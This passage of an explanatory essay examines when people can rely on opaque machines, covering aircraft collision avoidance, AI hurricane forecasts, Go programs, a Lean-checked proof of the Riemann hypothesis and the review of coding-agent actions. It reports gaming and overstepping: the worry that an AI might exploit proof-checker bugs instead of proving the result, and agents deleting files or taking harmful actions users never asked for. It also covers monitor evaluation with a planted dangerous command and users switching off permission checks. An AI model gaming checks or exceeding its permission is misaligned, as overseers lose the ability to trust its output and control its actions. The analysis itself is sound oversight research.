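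Pilots therefore have a clear duty to act on a machine's decision without waiting to understand it, but they often fail to respond as required. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to assess 1,176 advisories. Pilots met the strict industry standard, which requires them to reach the specified climb or descent rate within eight seconds, in 38% of cases. Compliance was 55% under a second method, which also counted pilots who were changing their rate quickly enough but had not yet reached the target. For advisories to climb or descend rather than level off, compliance was about a third at best.

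These figures do not mean that most pilots defied the machine. Eight seconds after an instruction to climb, 41% were moving the right way but too weakly, 24% had not responded, and only 3% had moved the wrong way. The study did not investigate why. Some pilots may have been slow because advisories are so rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, calculated that one occurred every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. Others may have doubted that they were in danger. In the United States, more than 80% of advisories occur during normal operations, according to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*. A pilot who has had a needless alert has a reason to respond more slowly to the next, whether or not the system is opaque.

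One remedy is an Airbus function that uses the autopilot to help crews follow TCAS advisories correctly, which gives the pilot less to do. If it becomes common, compliance will improve even if pilots' view of TCAS doesn't change.

### Replacing rules with a table of numbers

By the 2000s TCAS was producing too many needless alerts in crowded airspace, and its rules were hard to change. A small set of revisions took nearly six years because altering one rule could have unexpected effects elsewhere. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, for which a computer would generate the logic.

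Engineers start with a statistical model of encounters between aircraft. To build it, researchers took nine months of radar records covering much of the continental United States, picked out the occasions when aircraft came near each other, and fitted the model to them. The model can generate millions of realistic encounters, including dangerous ones that are too rare to collect.

The version meant to replace TCAS describes each encounter with five quantities: the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. Its model gives the probability of each situation that could arise one second later, allowing for unexpected manoeuvres by the other aircraft and slow reactions by the pilot.

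The engineers then put a cost on each outcome. In an illustration by Castle, a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. (A near collision means that the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.) Suppose that staying silent would lead to a near collision 3% of the time, and an instruction to climb would reduce this to 0.5%:

Stay silent: 3% × 1 = 0.03

Tell the pilot to climb: 0.01 + (0.5% × 1) = 0.015

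The instruction has the lower penalty. If silence carried a risk of only 1%, its penalty would be 0.01 and the computer would not issue an alert. With these penalties, an alert is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than one percentage point.

Those probabilities depend on what the system will do in the following seconds, so the computer works backwards, using a method called dynamic programming. It starts at the moment when the aircraft pass, where it can say at once which situations are near collisions. Then it steps back one second and calculates, for every situation and every possible advisory:

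cost of an advisory = its immediate cost + the average of the lowest costs in the situations that could follow, weighted by their probabilities

It stores the results, steps back another second, and repeats this until it has covered the whole encounter. This produces a very large table that gives the penalty for each advisory in each situation.

In flight, ACAS X consults this table every second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it considers several possible situations and weights each by its probability. If descending has a cost of 0.02 in a situation with a 75% probability and 0.30 in another with a 25% probability, its expected cost is 0.09. The system calculates this for each advisory and selects the one with the lowest expected cost. In Castle's example, silence had a cost of 0.8 and levelling off had a cost of 0.1, so the pilot would hear an instruction to level off.

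The designers understand the method completely, but nobody can tell the reason for an advisory by looking at the table. Sometimes the designers can work out a reason afterwards. For instance, when the other aircraft is at almost the same height and there is still time, the best choice may be to wait until it is clearer which of them will pass above. That choice followed from the probabilities and penalties, without anyone writing it down as a rule.

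Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that approval might be difficult because engineers might not be able to understand the logic directly. They said the safety community would need to be confident in the methods that had generated it. They expected simulations and flight tests to remain the core of the approval process, as they had been for TCAS.

### Where the new system did worse

Early tests showed why that process was necessary. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The computer had minimised the penalties it was given, but the engineers had set the penalty for reversals too low. They raised it for the first reversal and made it infinite for any further ones.

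Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of such changes over 15 months. By the end, ACAS X had a 59% lower risk of near collision than TCAS and reversed its advisories less than half as often. But it had to strengthen its advisories 6% more often, because it tried the gentlest manoeuvre first. The researchers also reviewed hundreds of encounters by hand and kept adjusting the system to suit pilots, who dislike being told to fly towards another aircraft's height even when that is safest.

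EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes an independent test using simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS X issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS. It was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when both pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% safer when one did not. The second result may matter more, since real pilots often respond late or weakly.

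EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, also listed five respects in which ACAS X did worse:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Safety between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft have a system | More effective | Slightly less effective |
| Very close encounters that produced an advisory | 97% | 85% |
| Departures of more than 300 feet from the planned height | Fewer | More |
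| Advisories to slowly climbing or descending aircraft about to level off 1,000 feet from another | 1 | 6 |
| Encounters without a traffic warning at least five seconds before the advisory | 71 | 104 |

In the very close encounters where the system gave no advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety from the missing advisories. EUROCONTROL judged the system acceptable, but recommended monitoring it in service and telling pilots about the missing advisories and late warnings. A regulator that required improvement in every type of encounter would have rejected the system, even though it was safer overall.

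Pilots had little reason to object to ACAS X. It gives the same advisories as TCAS on the same displays, and pilots need the same general training. A pilot who hears "descend" cannot tell whether the advisory came from TCAS's rules or ACAS X's table, though the change mattered greatly to the engineers who had to approve it. During development, airline pilots flew with ACAS X on ordinary routes across the United States for nine months.

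### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts where a storm will go and how strong it will become. For decades its main tools were computer models that solve physics equations for the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's AI model instead learned from past weather and storms, and produces a range of possible tracks and strengths for each storm. The center has used AI models since June 2025.

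Forecasters could not check a physics model's calculations by hand either, but its equations describe processes that meteorologists study, such as the winds that steer a storm. The AI model's internal numbers do not describe such processes. James Franklin, a former head of the center's team of hurricane specialists, told the Guardian in November 2025 that the forecasts seemed very good, but it nagged at him that the model was a kind of black box.

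AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that DeepMind's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. A coastal town can therefore get an equally accurate forecast a day earlier and use that day to prepare. The center now ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools.

In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, hurricane specialist Michael Lowry also compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% five days ahead, even though the forecasters had AI guidance available. It was about as accurate as they were at predicting storms' strength. The result on paths resembles the comparison of mortgage underwriters with Loan Prospector, but it covers only the few storms in part of one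 season.

The official forecast has purposes besides accuracy. If the predicted landfall jumped from Florida to Louisiana and back within a day, emergency managers might stop listening, so forecasters prefer to move it gradually. They also compare models, decide where to issue warnings, and explain the danger from wind and flooding to officials and the public. The model doesn't do these tasks, and someone still has to be accountable for the warning.

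A forecaster can rely on a model without following it fully, as happened with Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. About 40 of the 50 scenarios from DeepMind's model had the storm reaching category 5, the highest strength. Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, predicted very rapid strengthening to category 4, but wrote that he was not ready to forecast category 5 because the storm's track was uncertain. Melissa hit Jamaica as a category 5, so the model was right, but one storm is not enough to judge how much weight a forecaster should give it.

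Forecasters could accept the AI model gradually because they already used several others. They could put its track on the same map as the rest, see a few days later which was closest, and give that model more weight for the next storm. Participants in some of Dietvorst's experiments, by contrast, had to choose between a model and their own judgement. The center had long measured the errors of its models and its own forecasts, so it already had a way to compare them.

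### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. It has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo, another Google DeepMind program, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position, and combined them with a search of likely continuations. A player who studies with a program like this sees the moves it rates highest and its estimated chances of winning, but no reasons that a teacher would recognise.

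AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. A stronger version won 60 online games against leading professionals around the end of that year, then beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. By then it was clearly stronger than the best human players. Free programs of similar strength soon followed, and any professional could run one at home.

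Openings changed quickly. Teachers had long discouraged students from playing an early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner by placing a stone beneath an opponent's. The invader gains a little territory, but the opponent builds a strong position facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo played the invasion early, and professionals began to do the same.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared a program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move with its estimate after the move the program would have made. If the estimates were 49% and 52%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman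 programs appeared. They also played more moves that were previously untried in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), Choi, Kang and colleagues compared 749,190 moves by professional Go players with a program's choices. The players' moves began to match the program's more often, and improved most early in the game. Younger players improved more than older ones.

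The opening is also the easiest part to memorise, because the same positions come up often, so some of the improvement could be copying. Neither study can easily separate copying from understanding, since both use a program to rate moves, and a memorised move scores as well as one the player could explain. But players cannot consult a program during a tournament game, so when an opponent departs from the memorised sequence, they have to work out the reply themselves. This gives them good reason to look for an explanation even if the program doesn't supply one.

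Players disagree about whether AI has been good for the game. Zhou Ruiyang, a Chinese professional, said in 2017 that AlphaGo made players feel freer, because no move now seemed impossible. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, told the New York Times in 2024 that much of the old awe at originality and creativity had disappeared since AI arrived. South Korean fans admiringly call their leading player, Shin Jin-seo, "Shintelligence" because his moves are so like a machine's.

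Go professionals accepted programs mainly because of competition. A player who refused to study with one would lose games and prize money to opponents who did. Curiosity probably mattered too, since many players wanted to know the best move for its own sake.

Go programs that achieved superhuman results still had weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a rival program to find them in KataGo, one of the strongest free programs. The rival won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat the rival. One of its methods was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. Professionals had been studying with KataGo for years by then, but nobody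 seems to have noticed the flaw in ordinary play.

### The conditions that made reliance easier

Forecasters learn within days whether the machine was right about a storm's position, and Go players learn the result of a game within hours. An individual pilot may get only one advisory in eight years from the collision-avoidance system TCAS, and usually cannot tell what would have happened without it. But TCAS broadcasts a record of every advisory, and researchers collect these records and simulate millions more encounters. Pilots rely on what other people know about the outcomes, much as a patient relies on a drug trial.

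People in all three fields also agree on what counts as success. Forecasters can measure how many miles a forecast track was from the real one, and a Go player wins or loses. Success is harder to define in aviation, because safety conflicts with the need to avoid needless alerts, but regulators, manufacturers and pilots' unions negotiate that balance before a system enters service. Agreement is harder in medicine, where doctors could disagree about how many false alarms from REDMOD are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

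People tested these systems more when a failure could do more harm. ACAS X went through more than a decade of simulation, flight trials and revision. Forecasters adopted DeepMind's model much faster, because they could test it alongside their existing tools without acting on it. Go players could experiment as soon as they had the programs, because a bad move could lose them only a game.

Each machine also has a narrow task. TCAS handles the last minute before a possible collision, and it can't prevent every one. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, although TCAS worked as intended. A pilot who obeys it gives up control over the aircraft's height for a few seconds, which is much less than letting a machine decide where to fly. Similarly, a forecaster who adopts a model's storm track doesn't hand over the decision to order an evacuation.

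None of these groups needed an explanation before relying on the machine, which supports the claim. How much reluctance they had to overcome is less clear. The Russian crew at Überlingen followed the controller because their manual gave him priority, and neither they nor the pilots who responded slowly in the radar study are known to have objected to TCAS because it was opaque. Franklin's unease about the hurricane model comes closest to the reluctance the claim describes, and the center used the model anyway.

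A parole board has a much harder time learning whether to rely on a machine. It may wait years to find out whether a released prisoner commits another crime, and it never learns what the prisoners it kept in would have done if released.

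## When can checking take the place of understanding?

A parole board has to wait to see how its decisions turn out, but anyone can check a completed sudoku at once. Every row, column and box must contain the digits 1 to 9, and the check is the same whether a child or an opaque program filled in the grid. Verification means checking that an output is correct without needing to understand how a person or machine produced it. In November 2026 mathematicians relied on verification for the most famous open problem in their field.

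### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a "real" and an "imaginary" part) into another. The function is zero at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on). Riemann thought all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers spread along the number line, and thousands of published results depend on the assumption that he was right.

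On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. They started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem in a simpler branch of mathematics. Part of that method does not work for whole numbers, so they replaced that part with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

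Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, rather than as a paper. The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, spent a day running checks and declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026). At that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026).

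Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without any AI. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it, Understanding AI reported. Mathematicians had not yet reached a verdict on these 900 pages, which were meant for human readers, when they accepted 17 million lines that nobody had read.

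### How a proof checker works

Most of Lean helps people and AI models write proofs. It expands their shorthand into tiny steps in a simple logical language. A small part called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules and a few basic assumptions, or axioms.

Suppose a file contains proofs that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. Someone combines them to prove that 12 is even. The kernel applies the general rule to 12, which requires 12 to be a multiple of 4. It finds the proof of this in the file and accepts the conclusion. If someone cited the same two facts to prove that 14 is even, the kernel would reject the proof. The conclusion is true, but nothing in the file shows that 14 is a multiple of 4, and it isn't.

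The Riemann proof consists of a great many such steps. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one checker went through 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations on which the result depends.

Claude is an opaque system, but every step of the proof it wrote is in the file, so people can check the proof without knowing how Claude found it. The proof would have to pass the same check even if Claude had found it by a lucky guess. REDMOD, by contrast, gives the doctor a score for a patient without an argument that anyone could check.

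### Why one checker was not enough

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof, produced with help from AI, passed only because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers released a fix within an hour, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Until then, a malicious file could have used the bug to "prove" any statement.

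Other programmers have therefore written checkers in different programming languages. If two checkers have unrelated faults and each accepts one false proof in a thousand, both will accept only one in a million. But someone looking for faults can find one in each. The checker nanoda did not have the July bug, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that Kumar showed how one file could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda.

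Some people feared that an AI told to produce a proof might look for such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this worry theoretical because he has never seen an AI agent try it unasked. But *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious code.

Joachim Breitner's own answer was to build con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. He had just finished con-leche when Alpöge released the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on a powerful computer, while nanoda took 28 minutes. Some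 slower checks were still running when the Lean community announced its verdict, but no checker had found an error.

### Checking the question

A proof checker can establish that a file proves the statement at the top, but not that this is the statement people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives a Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this version. But if the mistake had made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem, Lean could have accepted a proof of something mathematicians had no interest in.

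For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the work was small. People had written the formal statement before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. The statement fits on one line: for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The ordinary zeta function has no value at 1.) Number theorists had vetted this line, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's file proved exactly the same statement.

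Other statements are much harder to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. He also describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. So people can rely on a checked proof without understanding it, but someone still has to understand the statement it proves.

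### What mathematicians accepted and what they still want

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times. But he told the New York Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Few mathematicians had doubted Riemann's conjecture, and many had hoped that a proof would require new ideas they could use elsewhere. Buzzard told Hindustan Times that mathematicians were in a "ridiculous" position, because they knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was.

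Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to publish a proof that he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, comparing him to someone who finds the proof in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Its president said the rules predate AI.

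Within two days Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the main step to thirteen assumptions and does not yet prove any of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Six kernels accepted this version too. No mathematician had yet read it through, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

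Mathematicians have therefore taken on what Zittrain calls intellectual debt, but they began to fill in the missing explanation within a week. They had a particular reason to do so, since understanding is much of what a number theorist wants from a proof.

### Why earlier computer proofs met resistance

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, then used a computer for more than 1,000 hours to rule out each arrangement. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, objected that nobody could survey the whole argument, so accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment. Doubts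 lingered until 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof-checking program accepted.

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that depended on long computer calculations. Twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but the debate continued, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then decided to have a computer check every step, a project he announced in January 2003 and finished in August 2014.

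Maynard was about as confident in the Riemann proof as the referees were in Hales's, yet his confidence ended the debate about correctness instead of prolonging it. This may be partly because anyone with a large enough computer could reduce the remaining doubt by running another checker. The referees couldn't do that because Hales's programs were written for a single proof, and no general tool could easily check them all.

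By 2026 mathematicians also had years of experience with Lean. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, asked the people who work on formal proofs to check a theorem because nobody else knew the area well enough. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that they confirmed it after half a year. AI has since made such work much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days.

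Checking can still require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, which was 13 million lines long, and his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. If only a few organisations can afford computers that can run the checks, everyone else has to take their word for the result.

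Mathematicians became less reluctant to accept computer proofs over these 50 years, as the claim predicts, but the machines' success did not lead them to lower their standards. They accepted the Riemann proof quickly because they could check it. OpenAI's models had an extraordinary record after the company's release in October, yet mathematicians still found a sign error that led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

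### Security proofs for ordinary software

The same method works for some properties of computer programs. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Anthropic's account of the project, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with seL4, an operating system core that took experts 20 person-years to verify.

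One of the new proofs concerns a library for RISC-V chips, a family of computer processors. It shows that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testers ordinarily try only some of those inputs and hope that the rest behave similarly. A company could rely on the proof without trusting Claude or reading its reasoning.

The result also does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A payroll program, for example, could be free of memory errors and underpay everyone. To rule that out, someone would have to write down exactly what each employee is owed, including every rule on overtime, tax and sick leave. Hardly anything people want from software can be stated as briefly as the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on one line.

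### Other substitutes for understanding

Nobody can prove mathematically that a patient has cancer, so a doctor needs another kind of evidence. The table ranks the main substitutes for understanding from strongest to weakest.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The result holds in every case that the statement covers | Whether the statement is the right one |
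| Frequent outcome feedback | How often the machine is right on real cases | Rare failures, and what a different decision would have led to |
| Randomised trial | Whether using the machine leads to better results | Later versions of the machine and different groups of people |
| Simulation | How the machine behaves in millions of situations, including dangerous ones | Whether the simulation resembles the world |
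| Expert opinion | Whether the answer seems sensible to someone who knows the field | Whether the experts are right |

Ranking feedback above trials is debatable. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the machine's advice, so a large difference in results between the groups probably comes from the advice. Feedback alone can't show this. If a doctor treats everyone a program flags and 90% of them recover, the doctor doesn't know how many would have recovered anyway. Feedback ranks higher here because it continues after the machine is in use. Hurricane forecasters would soon notice if an update made a model worse, whereas a trial covers only the version the researchers tested.

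That advantage disappears when the decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. If a parole board keeps someone in prison, for example, it can't learn whether that person would have reoffended on release. An experiment would then be better, if a court allowed one. Feedback can also fail to reveal a serious weakness that rarely comes up, like the one in the Go program KataGo.

Simulation is most useful where real failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Engineers could base simulations for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X on radar records, but a simulation of how voters would respond to a new tax has no comparable basis.

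Expert opinion comes last because the machine is supposed to outperform experts. They can often recognise a good answer they could not have found, just as a weak sudoku player can recognise a correct solution. But if they can't check the answer, their disagreement with the machine doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### How many decisions does it take?

Suppose a machine makes the right decision 90% of the time and the best expert does so 85% of the time. Someone who knows only their results wants to establish that the machine is better. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of decisions that each must make is:

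n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 686

The figures 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% standards, and 0.875 is the average of the two accuracies. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps are very hard to detect. If the machine were right 87.5% of the time, the number would rise to about 3,000.

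A bank that makes hundreds of small loans a day would reach 686 decisions within a week, though it would wait longer to see who repaid. A central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year would need about 86 years to make that many decisions.

That figure assumes that the machine's mistakes are unrelated to those of the bank's committee. If they tend to go wrong at the same meetings, the comparison takes less time. In the most favourable case, where the machine is never wrong when the committee is right, it would still take roughly 160 meetings, or 20 years. It would also take less time if the gap in accuracy were much wider. If the machine were right 95% of the time and the committee 75%, about 49 meetings, or six years, would be enough to show that the machine was better.

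Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty, even when there are plenty of cases to check. To show that one program detects 90% of hidden cancers and another 85%, researchers would need to test each program on 686 patients with cancer. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, they would need 68,600 scans for each program.

The central bank would also struggle to judge each decision, because a change in interest rates can take a year or two to have its full effect and nobody sees what another rate would have done. Economists would disagree about which decisions were right, since reducing inflation can increase unemployment. The bank would also replace the machine many times within 86 years, and the first version's record would be weak evidence of how well the latest one works.

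Where outcomes are rare, slow or disputed, people may therefore never establish that a machine "clearly outperforms" the best person. According to the claim, reluctance will fade once they have established this, so people may never be able to test the claim properly in these fields. A central bank might still follow a machine because other banks did, because its staff could no longer manage without one, or because it was impressed by the machine's record in mathematics. But none of these reasons would show that the machine was better at setting interest rates.

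### When experts are the measure

When there are no outcomes to count, researchers often compare a machine's answers with those of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this to test whether AI models can judge research on AI safety. Each model had to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the paper estimates that humans would agree with them about 77% of the time.

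Random guessing would score about 50%, and with only 92 pairs, luck could easily move that score by ten points in either direction, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

The 77% agreement between experts also limits what the test could show about a much better machine. Suppose every pair has a right answer and experts make mistakes independently of one another. Two experts who are each right about 87% of the time will then agree on about 77% of pairs: the 75% where both are right and the 2% where both are wrong. A machine that was always right would match one expert's labels only about 87% of the time. About 12 of its 92 answers would count as wrong, and nobody could tell from the score that the mistakes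 were the expert's.

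## Can people keep reviewing machines that work faster than they do?

People who supervise a machine at work often can't take their time the way experts labeling research proposals for a test can, because the machine produces more while they are still judging what it has already done.

The fullest records of this kind of supervision come from coding agents, AI programs that write software by editing files and running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code. Each user instruction led to around ten actions and an average of 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. A few very long turns raise the average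 word count, so the typical gap between reading time and working time is smaller, but a user who read everything would still fall behind.

The user also has to check both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes while producing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of those actions may never appear in the code. If the agent deletes the wrong file, a developer could read every line of the finished program and not find out.

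### Approving almost everything

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve many requests in a row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve.

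A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 of them. Plans are also easier to judge than permission requests. A plan describes what the agent means to do, which users can compare with what they wanted, while a permission request may show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a script can look routine whatever the script contains, so reading the request more carefully would not have helped.

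By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told it to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than because their trust is growing.

### A test with a planted command

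Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to see how well people review permission requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. An AI model checking the same commands stopped 89% of them.

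The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the human reviewers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone, so the human reviewers would have added about half a percentage point of protection.

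About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. But fatigue can't be the whole problem, because even among testers who saw the command early, about five in six missed it.

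The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work, because they were using a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. The danger was also meant to be obvious from the command, which probably suited the automated check. An engineer who knew that colleagues were still using an old database might stop a deletion that a program would classify as harmless. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, since it sells the agent and says that business customers who use automatic review complete about 25% more code changes.

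Weaker evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own settings, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs.

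The automated check did less well in an earlier test, where Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The check uses a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower model that reconsiders whatever the filter blocks. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower model cut false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. The designers accepted some extra risk to avoid interrupting people, much as users do when they switch approval off.

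On 14 August 2026 the company made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anyone who keeps the default now relies on one opaque system to supervise another.

The claim predicts this kind of change in behavior, but better performance does not fully explain it. Users were already accepting 93% of requests before the company published its comparison of human and automatic review. Some had probably seen the agent do good work for months. Others may have been tired of the questions and would have approved a worse agent's requests too.

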